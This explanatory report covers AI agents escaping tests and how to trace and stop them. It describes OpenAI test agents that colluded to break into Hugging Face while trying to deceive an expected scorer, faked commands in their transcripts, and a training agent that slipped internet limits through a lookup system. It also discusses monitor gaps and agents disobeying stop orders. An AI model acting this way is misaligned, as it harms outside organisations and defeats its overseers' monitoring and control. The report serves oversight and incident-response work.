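Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

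Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and roughly 700 of those joined the attack. Among the 533 agents that had already been using the board for some hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part because they thought it would help the group's efforts to cheat and because they generally tended to help other agents.

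OpenAI writes that the agents broke into Hugging Face because they wanted to find solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into the target program. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents developed a cheat that could calculate the flag for any task. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way, and they hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them deceive it.

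OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated, without attacking anyone.

The belief in a scorer also led agents to fake entries in their transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The researchers found only small experiments of this kind, which were easy to recognise, but these showed that the agents could falsify part of the record an investigator would rely on. The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, which would have given a monitor much clearer evidence than their recorded actions.

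Wijk and colleagues disclose several limits of their study. They estimate that they saw a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. They could not query the research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also acknowledge considering that harsh criticism might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

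The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. They saw no sign that it lied, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

The investigation also excluded the earlier incidents in training, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's response, so it explains why the agents attacked but not why people let them continue. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check key findings, but the only detailed public account of the decisions in May, June and July comes from OpenAI itself.

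### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have caught the attack?

OpenAI claims the safeguards it uses in its products would have flagged the behavior as unsafe. It offers three pieces of evidence, all from its own tests.

The filters that block dangerous requests about hacking would plausibly have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym, but this proves little because ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks. The filters would flag honest attempts as well as attacks on another company, so responders could not use them to decide which run to stop. OpenAI had switched the filters off because they would have made the test impossible to run.

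Second, agents were far less likely to attack systems outside their task when they used the harness and instructions from OpenAI's products. The rate could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. This is evidence that the product setup helps prevent attacks, not that it helps detect them. If the reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. The attack would have been much smaller but could still have caused harm, because a single agent found both the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

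Third, OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer, a model that checks risky actions before they happen, on some transcripts from the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. This is the most relevant result, since an attack with many steps is likely to fail if most of them are blocked. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and doesn't say how many transcripts it used or how often the reviewer raised false alarms. Replaying old transcripts also cannot show how persistent agents would have responded to being blocked, or whether one of them would have found a way past the reviewer and told the others.

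Wijk and colleagues did not test the claim, but they thought the filters would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. It is therefore plausible that a customer's agents would have been much less likely to succeed. The claim is less relevant to OpenAI's handling of the incident, because a security tool detected the activity two weeks before the intrusion and the people who examined it let it continue.

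OpenAI also says that if the monitor it has introduced since the attack had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI improved its detection with hindsight, so the monitor should perform well on this case. Even if the estimate is right, the alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

### New rules for monitoring and stopping

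OpenAI's plan covers both problems. The company has extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and wants to cover all work where models can use tools. The monitors look for behavior such as deception, attempts to bypass safeguards and data theft. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying, and it pages them at any hour for the most serious alerts.

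The most important change is that staff who receive such a page are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule, the alert of 27 June would have been hard to dismiss as a false alarm, because the responders had confirmed what the agents were doing.

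OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviors that require escalation, including unauthorized coordination between agents. It is clarifying who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a restart. It is also building tools that can halt every test of a given type at once, and tools that end a test if nobody answers a page.

If both time limits hold, OpenAI would pause a suspicious run within about an hour. That would have been fast enough after a warning on 9 or 10 July, but too slow if the first warning had come with the intrusion, because the agents needed only 26 minutes to obtain and share Hugging Face's credentials. The plan therefore depends on monitors detecting an escape from the sandbox before the agents reach anyone else.

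### The test on 20 September

An incident tested the plan less than a month after OpenAI published it. On Sunday, 20 September, an agent in a training run had to identify a person from a few biographical clues. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes what happened, quoting OpenAI. The agent had access only to a stored copy of the web, and its search tool returned useless results. The agent looked for other ways to find the answer and discovered that the system for looking up internet addresses could still reach the live internet. It used that system to send questions to a public chatbot. After receiving a correct answer to a test question, it sent 18 more.

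A human reviewer acknowledged an alert. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which led to confusion about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

Monitoring worked better in September than in July, but the stop did not meet the plan's standard. It took two and a half hours, five times the 30 minutes that staff have to rule out a false alarm. That may still be faster than on 19 July, when OpenAI took more than five and a half hours, but the July figure counts from the alert rather than from a person's acknowledgement. The September agent did little damage because it only asked a chatbot some questions. The same delay on 11 July would have given the agents five times as long as they needed to take Hugging Face's credentials.

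OpenAI had relied on an automatic stop. When the stop failed, staff did not know whether the run was still going because of a fault or because it was allowed to continue. The new rule, under which staff must pause whenever they are unsure, should have settled this.

OpenAI's next decision was much more cautious than the one it made in July. It abandoned training that model, even though its reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour. It then paused all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested its defences further. Other pressures may have contributed. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* notes that the pause came shortly after reports that agents had exceeded their tasks on US government websites.

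OpenAI resumed training and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. The wider pause was probably a little shorter, since OpenAI decided on it after stopping the first run. OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, an early report of the announcement by Singh, dates the incident to 2 September, but that date fits neither OpenAI's account nor the 11-day gap.

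The conditions for restarting were stricter than on 7 July. OpenAI barred the models from the internet during training and added two independent barriers, either of which would have blocked the agent's route in September. It also had teams of agents try to break out of the repaired system. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and found new ways to communicate. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they exposed and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down runs before it resumed training.

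OpenAI reports that its test agents found no route to the internet that was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors. There may therefore still be easy routes that the monitors can see, and these are safe only if someone stops the agent quickly. The Tribune does not report how long it now takes to stop an agent.

The monitors may also have gaps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

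Hugging Face was one of many organisations affected. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and by 23 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

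## How is an agent's activity traced from one organisation to another?

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, each company held part of the evidence, and they did not combine it until a week after the attack ended. Evidence is split like this whenever an agent works outside its deployer's systems. The deployer sees the agent's request but not every consequence, while the service provider sees the consequence on its own system but may not know that an agent caused it or who runs that agent. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that passes malicious instructions to someone else's agent. The first agent's deployer cannot see what the second agent then does.

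### Four hotels for one conference

Suppose a company asks its agent, which runs at deployer A, to reserve 30 hotel rooms for a conference. The agent starts four sub-agents (agents started by another agent) at deployer B and tells each to try a different hotel. When one sub-agent confirms a booking, the main agent reports success and ends its session. The other three sub-agents keep running and each book 30 rooms too, so the company now has 120 rooms reserved when it needed 30.

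| Party | What its records show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer A | An instruction for 30 rooms, the start of four sub-agents and one confirmed booking | The three later bookings |
| Deployer B | Four sessions, each of which booked 30 rooms as instructed | That the company wanted only 30 rooms in total |
| Each hotel | One ordinary booking for 30 rooms | The other three bookings, and that an agent made this one |

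Nobody sees a mistake in their own records, and existing tools help only a little. Many services issue OAuth tokens, which let software use a person's account without the password. But each token works at only one service, so it cannot connect the four bookings or link a sub-agent to the agent that started it. Internet addresses are also of limited use for tracing because they change and many users may share one.

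### Joining the records

Three pieces of information could connect these records: an agent identifier, a link to a responsible person or company, and a shared task reference.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving each agent instance an ID, much as every aircraft has its own tail number. The ID contains a unique identifier, which could have one part for the system and one for the instance, and further information called attributes. They tentatively suggest three attributes: a document describing the system, a list of the system's past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that started this one or were started by it.

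Identity binding links an agent's activity to a responsible party. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al.) defines it as verifying someone's identity and then connecting that identity to an agent or its actions. Similarly, a car's licence plate leads to the owner through a registry without displaying the owner's name.

A task reference is a number that accompanies every request made for the same task. In the hotel example, the three pieces would work together as follows:

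1. **Bind.** Deployer A checks the company's registration when it opens an account, and links the company to its agents.
2. **Identify.** A gives the main agent an identifier and the task a reference number, and signs both digitally.
3. **Pass on.** B gives each sub-agent its own identifier, records the main agent as its parent, and attaches the same task reference.
4. **Store.** Each hotel keeps the sub-agent's identifier and the task reference with its booking.
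5. **Report.** One hotel receives no guest list. It writes to B and quotes both references.
6. **Connect.** B uses the task reference to find the other three sessions. It sees four bookings and alerts A.
7. **Resolve.** A finds the original instruction and asks the company which booking to keep. B tells the other three hotels.

The hotels don't have to learn what else the company's agents do, and B never has to read the company's original instruction. In this example, B could also find the other sub-agents from the parent links alone. But if the main agent were arranging ten conferences at once, B would need the task reference to tell which bookings belonged together.

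Each party has to keep the references and pass them on. If the hotel, B and A each do so 80% of the time, independently, the hotel's report reaches the company in 0.8³ = 51% of cases. At 95% each, the figure is 86%. Identifiers therefore become much more useful as more organisations adopt them.

*IDs for AI Systems* applies the same idea to a user whose agent makes scam phone calls through sub-agents at several deployers. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with its call records. When victims complain, the police get the deployers' logs and follow the parent links back to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that IDs might only save time, since the police could trace internet addresses instead. The scammer could also avoid deployers that issue IDs, unless telephone companies refuse calls from agents without them.

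A deployer also has to decide when an agent counts as a new instance. Chan and colleagues suggest that a saved session should keep its ID when the user reopens it, because its past incidents may still be relevant. If the user asks for a second answer and continues from both versions, each branch should get its own ID and a link to the common origin. A user can evade this tracking by copying the text of an old session into a new one. Catching this would require the deployer to compare the contents of the user's sessions, which is invasive and may be justified only when the stakes are high.

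### Can the hotel trust an identifier?

Anyone can copy an identifier written in plain text. *IDs for AI Systems* lists four conditions for trusting one. The ID must arrive unchanged, come from its claimed author and belong to the agent that presents it, and the recipient must trust that author. An attacker can break each of the technical conditions in a different way:

| Attack | Example | Possible defence |
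|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Someone changes the ID on its way to the hotel | An encrypted connection |
| ID spoofing | Someone invents an ID and claims that B issued it | B's digital signature |
| Instance spoofing | Someone attaches a genuine ID to a different agent | A cryptographic link between the ID and the particular request |

These defences do not ensure that the information in an ID is accurate. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the document that described the model. An ID that pointed to that document would have passed every technical check but given its reader outdated information.

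Attackers can also steal the credentials behind an identifier. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, finalised guidelines in September on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. One defence ties a token to a secret key, so that a stolen copy is harder to use. Tokens that expire quickly also limit the damage from theft.

An attacker could forge someone else's ID and have an agent send spam under it. The innocent user might lack the money or expertise to prove that the ID system had failed, so Chan and colleagues advise investigators not to rely on an ID as their only evidence.

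### What deployed agents disclose

At the end of 2025, few widely used agents offered a verifiable identifier. Most of the 30 agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Staufer and colleagues found only one, ChatGPT Agent, that digitally signs its requests. A website can check the signature against a public key to confirm that ChatGPT Agent sent the request. This would lead an investigator to OpenAI, but the signature alone does not identify the user or task.

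Six of the 30 agents send the same kind of browser details as Chrome and connect from home or local internet addresses, so their traffic looks human. One company, Browser Use, advertises that its agent can get past systems designed to block bots. Business platforms generally leave disclosure to their customers, so the company in the hotel example would be responsible for telling hotels about its agents, even though it may not know those agents exist.

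Companies have a reason not to identify their agents, because websites can block agents they recognise. The AI company Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works "just like a human assistant", and so need not follow the rules that websites publish for automated visitors. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself. As long as websites mostly respond to identified agents by blocking them, more companies may hide their agents. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that websites could instead reward identified agents, for example by exempting them from CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out.

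Some entries in the index may be incomplete or out of date. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies made substantive comments. Some practices may also have changed during 2026.

### Identity standards in late 2026

NIST has been working on a common approach since February 2026, when it published a concept paper on identity for AI agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST asked in the paper whether an agent should keep one identity or receive a new one for each task. A permanent identity makes it easier to connect incidents over time, but it also lets others build a longer record of the user's activities.

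ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* lists several existing standards that the concept paper drew on, including OAuth and SPIFFE, a standard for identifying pieces of software. NIST received more than 600 responses.

In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) made NIST's case for giving agents a strong identity foundation. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese summary of the post, explains the danger of letting an agent use its owner's login. The service then cannot easily tell whether the person or the agent acted, which matters for bank transfers and medical records. The post also mentions Transaction Tokens, which pass permission information along a chain of requests. Such a token might also carry a task reference like the one in the hotel example.

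NIST followed this with ten design principles on 27 October. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) presents them, and Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have an identity distinct from those of the people and systems it works for, and investigators should be able to trace the agent to whoever launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Its actions should go into a record that it cannot alter and that reveals any tampering.

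These principles closely match the first two parts of the hotel scheme. But NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten, and as of late 2026 it still had to demonstrate them in practice and publish a detailed guide. Consumer agents are a particular problem because there is no settled way for a service to tell a person from that person's agent.

### What an incident report should contain

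An organisation harmed by an agent needs an identifier, but it also has to know whom to tell, and that person has to be able to act on the report. In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that NIST's AI safety playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed.

Reports can travel in either direction. A service provider asks a deployer to stop an agent, or a deployer warns a service provider that its agent has got in. A useful report contains:

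- the agent identifier and task reference, if the sender has them
- the time of each relevant request, with the time zone
- what the agent did, and how the sender knows
- whether the activity is continuing, and when its effects will become irreversible
- what the sender wants the recipient to do, such as stop the agent, preserve its logs or repair a weakness
- the name and phone number of someone who can answer questions and act

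Time zones are easy to overlook. An intrusion that OpenAI's staff in San Francisco would date to one evening may appear in an Australian log under the next day's date.

The report should go first to whoever can end the harm, which is the deployer while the agent is still running, or the service provider if the agent has finished but left a weakness open. Each organisation should publish a contact for such reports, staffed at all hours by people with the authority to pause an agent or disconnect a system.

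The deadline for a report should depend on how fast the harm grows. Waiting until the investigation is complete will often be too late, so the sender can report in two parts. Within an hour of discovering an incident that may be continuing, the sender would report only the known facts. A fuller account could follow days later. Deadlines for informing the public are separate. A ministerial adviser's email, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, cites news reports that OpenAI planned to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation.

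A reporting system also has to withstand false reports. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues warn that agents may become good at writing convincing false reports, which attackers could use to distract regulators from real incidents. They suggest verifying who sends each report. If a report quotes a shared identifier and a time, the deployer can also quickly check them against its own logs.

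Suppose a deployer receives 1,000 reports a day, of which 20 are genuine. A matching log entry exists for 18 of the genuine reports and 49 of the false ones. If staff read these 67 reports first, 27% of them will be genuine, compared with 2% of all reports. But the other 933 include two genuine reports, so staff cannot simply discard the rest. A match also proves only that the agent contacted the service, not that it did any harm.

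Reports are especially important for agents that people run on their own computers, because no deployer monitors them. The organisations these agents affect may be the only source of information. Chan and colleagues also suggest that agents could report incidents they encounter. Companies may fear that reporting their own failures will damage their reputation, and confidential reporting, as in aviation, could make them more willing to report.

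### Who noticed three recent intrusions?

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude Code for espionage. Anthropic believed that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned the accounts involved, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

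Each target could see only the attack on itself, while Anthropic could see the accounts behind all the attacks. Agent identifiers would probably have added little, because spies have good reason to remove them. It mattered more that Anthropic, as the deployer, could examine the activity and close the accounts.

In the other two cases, an AI company's own tests caused the intrusions. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anthropic was both the deployer and the user, so it didn't have to identify a customer or ask anyone else to stop the agents.

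The last case involved Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It then broke into Medicare's public statistics portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June (18 June in the US).

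| Case | Who noticed | When | Whom the company told |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic | Mid-September 2025, during the campaign | Affected organisations and authorities while it investigated; the public in November |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic | By 30 July 2026, for breaches dating back to April | The public on 30 July |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | By 12 August 2026, up to 54 days after the intrusion | Services Australia on 10 September |

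In all three cases the AI company found the problem, which suggests that deployers' records are valuable. But three cases that companies chose to disclose cannot show how many intrusions those companies missed. Service providers can also notice a problem first, as Hugging Face did.

Anthropic caught the spies while they were still active, whereas OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only when it looked back over what Information Age describes as billions of test and training runs. OpenAI had the evidence from the start, but nobody noticed it for weeks.

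### From an intrusion to an inbox

OpenAI's review had found the Medicare intrusion by 12 August, but the company did not report it for another 29 days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". A two-part report would have let OpenAI warn the agency in August while it kept investigating.

At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public. OpenAI wrote that the model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and had then read parts of internal files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. The company had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records. It offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

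Staff did not read the email until 2:12 p.m. the next day, 35 and a half hours after it arrived. After the weekend, the agency confirmed the weakness on Tuesday, 15 September, and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. Services Australia's security centre works around the clock, so a phone call there could have started the investigation on the night of the email.

About 88.5 days passed between the intrusion and the closing of the portal, and about 83 of them came before OpenAI sent its email. A better system for receiving warnings would have saved a few days, while earlier detection and a prompt warning by OpenAI could have saved months.

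The damage was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The delay still mattered because anyone else who found the weakness could have used it until the portal closed.

A signed identifier on the agent's requests would have let Services Australia trace the intrusion to OpenAI within minutes, but only if staff had noticed it. The agency began to investigate only after it read the email. An identifier also might not have led the body the agent tried first to give a warning. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent's contact with other Australian sites appeared "entirely normal".

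Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay and for using a public mailbox. His office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute all learned of the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email. Other agencies could have checked their own systems sooner if they had known earlier, but this internal delay did not prolong the exposure because the portal had been offline for four days.

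The government also worried about what OpenAI might publish. The agency's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A short delay in publishing can protect a victim that is still repairing its system, but a longer one leaves other organisations with the same weakness unaware of the danger.

### Surveillance, secrets and excluded users

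A system for tracing harmful agents can also be used to track people whose agents are harmless. If an agent uses the same identifier everywhere, websites can compare records and follow its user, as they do with cookies. *IDs for AI Systems* warns that even an ID without a name may expose someone, because the times and details of an agent's activities can reveal who is using it. Services might also use the records to rank users and deny some access because of misleading statistical patterns.

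One response is to give the agent a different identifier at each service and let only the deployer link them. The four hotels could then no longer identify the company's agents by comparing bookings. The shared task reference would also have to be dropped or made different at each hotel, since the hotels could otherwise compare that instead. Only the deployers could then discover the duplicate bookings. This protects users from service providers by giving deployers more control over investigations.

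Another reply is to limit access to the records. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues distinguish between how much detail a reader can see and how many records. A regulator might see statistics, records without names or fully identifiable records. It might have access to all of them, to the results of approved searches or only to particular records for which it shows a compelling need. Access can also depend on size. US regulators of commodity trading collect identifying information on traders above a certain size, so that they can combine accounts held at different brokers. A similar threshold for agents could exempt small purchases.

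Tracing an agent's activity can also expose business secrets. The sequence of an agent's requests might reveal a planned takeover or a company's suppliers, and its instructions may contain confidential methods. With selective disclosure, a service could learn only the fact it needs. For instance, a trusted auditor might confirm to the hotel that nobody has inserted malicious instructions into an agent's history, without showing it the history. But the auditor would have to read that history, so the company would be sharing its secrets with one more organisation.

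Companies can better protect confidential information by storing less of it, but then there may be nothing left to trace. *Visibility into AI Agents* notes that, as of 2024, Google's no-logging arrangement for business customers kept logs for 72 hours. Records kept only that long would have been gone weeks before OpenAI looked back at the Medicare intrusion. A deployer could delete the contents sooner and keep the identifiers, times and recipients for longer. Those records would show that an agent had contacted a hotel, but not always what it had done there.

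Some users will have no identifier because they run their own agents. If banks, shops and telephone companies accepted only agents from a few approved deployers, these users would have to switch to one of those deployers or lose access to the services. The approved deployers might collect excessive data or offer agents that work poorly in a user's language. They would also become more powerful, and a failure at one of them would affect more people.

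Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free security certificates to websites. A similar service could issue IDs to people who run their own agents. This would reduce the power of large deployers, but an automatically issued ID would not show that an agent's owner is honest or will answer complaints. Online services could therefore require a verified owner for large payments and let unidentified agents do ordinary searches at a limited rate. Criminals could still lend or borrow IDs.

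### Can a trusted intermediary hold the records?

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could keep a record of who owns an agent. It would reveal the owner only when someone has a good reason to know, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

In the hotel example, an intermediary could give the hotels a reference number in place of the company's name. This would hide the company's identity from the hotels, but not from deployer A, which knows its own customers. To hide it from A as well, the intermediary would have to verify customers and collect their payments itself. It would then hold the identities of many deployers' customers, which would make it an attractive target for hackers and governments.

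An intermediary can also do its job badly. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not carry out the checks it claimed to make. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. Outside audits could help, as could publishing how often the intermediary reveals identities and to whom.

These safeguards take time, but an agent can be stopped without anyone learning who owns it. The hotel only needs to reach someone at deployer B who can find the session and end it. The identifier should therefore direct the hotel straight to B's on-duty staff. The intermediary can withhold the owner's name until someone seeks compensation or suspects a crime. If B does not answer, the hotel can refuse further requests from that agent, but the agent can still book rooms elsewhere.

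## How is an agent stopped when its work is spread over several services?

If one hotel turns an agent away, the agent still has its model, its accounts at other services and any sub-agents it has started, and a different company may control each of these. In experiments, agents have not always obeyed instructions to stop, so stopping an agent reliably requires controls outside it.

### Seven places to stop an agent

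The table lists the main places where people can stop an agent. The speeds are rough because they depend on how each company has set up its systems. They also exclude the time it takes to reach the person in control.

| Place | Who controls it | How fast it works | What survives | Harmless activity it interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | The model's provider, or the deployer through its account there | At the agent's next request to the model, usually within seconds | Running scripts, queued payments, valid credentials | Other agents that share the same account or key |
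| Harness | The deployer | Within seconds, unless it waits for a running tool to finish | Sub-agents on other computers, queued jobs | Usually only this agent's task |
| Credentials | Whoever issued them | From seconds to the remaining life of the token | Requests that services have already accepted | People and programs that use the same credentials |
| Network | The company's network staff, or its cloud or internet provider | Within seconds for new connections | The agent itself, and anything it started elsewhere | Other programs on the same part of the network |
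| Host computer | Its owner, or the cloud company that rents it out | Seconds to minutes | Copies and sub-agents on other computers | Everything else on that computer |
| Service account | The service provider, or the customer's account administrator | Within seconds | The agent's work at all other services | Employees who use the same account |
| Agent channel | The service provider | Within seconds | Agents that use the ordinary website | All other agents at that service |

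Cutting off an agent's access to its model is effective because the model chooses every step, and without the model the harness receives no new requests to carry out. But the harness may still finish what the model has already requested. Some harnesses also switch to another provider's model when the usual one does not respond, in which case stopping the agent requires blocking access to both models.

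Revoking credentials is less predictable. Some services check with the issuer that a token is still valid each time an agent presents it, so a revocation takes effect on the next request. Others check only the token's signature and expiry time, so they accept a revoked token until it expires unless they also keep a list of revoked ones. Many systems issue a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that software can exchange for new tokens without asking the user. If someone revokes only the short-lived token, the agent can use the refresh token to get another.

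A network block leaves the agent running. When Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents in July, one of them waited, and it could have carried on if staff had lifted the block too early. Some network rules also apply only to new connections, so staff may have to close the open ones separately.

Network traffic can also reveal that an agent needs stopping. On 28 July 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a test of agents' hacking skills. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, though the agents had longer than that to act. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet, across 10 of the test's 122 runs. The agents were running on AISI's own systems, so AISI presumably did not need an outside company's help to stop them.

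### A purchasing agent that keeps buying

Suppose a chain of bakeries uses an agent to buy flour. The agent emails suppliers, places orders on one supplier's website and pays through a payment service. It has also started a sub-agent on a rented cloud computer. The sub-agent buys $2,000 of flour every ten minutes and pays with a copy of the main agent's token for the payment service.

At 14:00, a manager finds that the agents have already bought ten times as much flour as the bakeries need. The token is valid for another 60 minutes, and an $8,000 payment is in the payment service's queue for 14:30. The manager presses the stop button in the harness, which ends the main agent's session. The following then happens:

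| Time | What continues |
|---|---|
| 14:10 to 14:50 | The sub-agent makes five more purchases, for $10,000 in total |
| 14:30 | The payment service sends the queued $8,000 |
| 15:00 | The token expires, but the sub-agent can still send emails and place unpaid orders on the supplier's website |

The bakeries therefore spend another $18,000 in the hour after the manager presses stop. If the sub-agent also has a refresh token, it can keep paying after 15:00. The supplier's staff also keep working on the agent's behalf, loading flour onto a lorry in response to its emails.

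The company could have prevented all of these payments by closing the other routes in a suitable order:

| Step | Who acts | Action | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Payments, by 14:02 | Finance manager, through the payment service | Hold all payments from the agent's account, including the queued one, and revoke its tokens | The service lists the $8,000 as held, and an attempt to read the balance with the old token fails |
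| 2. Model access, by 14:03 | Administrator of the account with the model provider | Disable the key that the agent and its sub-agents use | The provider's records show only refused requests after that time |
| 3. Harness, by 14:05 | Engineer on duty | End the main agent's session, and block new sub-agents and scheduled jobs | The harness lists no running tools and no waiting jobs |
| 4. Second computer, by 14:08 | Cloud administrator | Disconnect it from the network, copy its memory and disk, then end the sub-agent | The cloud company's control page shows the computer as disconnected, then as stopped |
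| 5. Other accounts, by 14:15 | Email administrator and the supplier's customer service | Log the agent out everywhere, change the passwords, cancel scheduled emails and hold the deliveries | Neither account has an open session, and the supplier confirms the hold |
| 6. Watch, until 14:45 | Someone who carried out none of these steps | Compare the services' records with the activity logs | No new request, order, payment or email for 30 minutes |

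The payments come first because they are the hardest effect to reverse and have the nearest deadline. Holding them also works on both agents, wherever they run. Model access comes next because the company may not know about every sub-agent, and disabling a shared key also stops the ones it has missed. If several people are available, they can do the first five steps at the same time.

Each activity ends when someone removes any one thing that it cannot do without, and the agent has stopped only when its last activity has ended. For each activity, the company can therefore look for the earliest cut that would end it. The latest of these times is when the whole agent stops:

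**time of full stop = latest, over all activities, of (earliest cut that ends that activity)**

In the example, the queued payment is cut off at 14:02, and neither agent can choose a new action after 14:03. If the sub-agent had already started a script on the cloud computer, the script would run until 14:08. The agents' own activity therefore ends by 14:08, eight minutes after the manager noticed the problem. If the manager stopped only the harness, nothing would cut off the queued payment.

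The formula also shows where extra controls would be wasted. The main agent depends on its harness, its model and its own computer, so removing any one of them would stop it. But having all three ways to stop the main agent would not stop a payment that depends only on the payment service. Before using the agent, the company needs a list of every service that can act on the agent's behalf after the agent itself has stopped, with the name of a person who can stop each service.

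The order of the steps also affects other work. If the agent shares a payment account with the rest of the company, the hold in the first step could delay the bakers' wages. If the agent has its own payment account and model key, staff can act on a suspicion without stopping anyone else's work.

A lack of activity is weak evidence that everything has ended. The sub-agent buys every ten minutes, so half an hour without a purchase covers three of its usual intervals, but a job that runs once a day would also show no activity in that time. Staff also have to look for scheduled jobs, unexpired credentials and other rented computers. They should take the evidence from the services, because the agent's own log does not include what the payment service did after the session ended.

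### Pulling the plug

In a blog post on 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to prepare for this kind of shutdown. The post followed several incidents in which AI agents had done things nobody had approved. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, formal guidance will eventually replace it.

Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, quotes the NCSC's central demand that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately. The NCSC warns that ending the AI process may not be enough, so it recommends controls that can quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its communications with the infrastructure that runs its model.

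Cutting an agent off from its model stops it from deciding on new actions, but a program it wrote earlier may still be sending data out. Cutting off the network stops that program from reaching anyone, but the agent can still decide and act inside its own environment. Doing both stops most of what an agent can do from the organisation's own computers.

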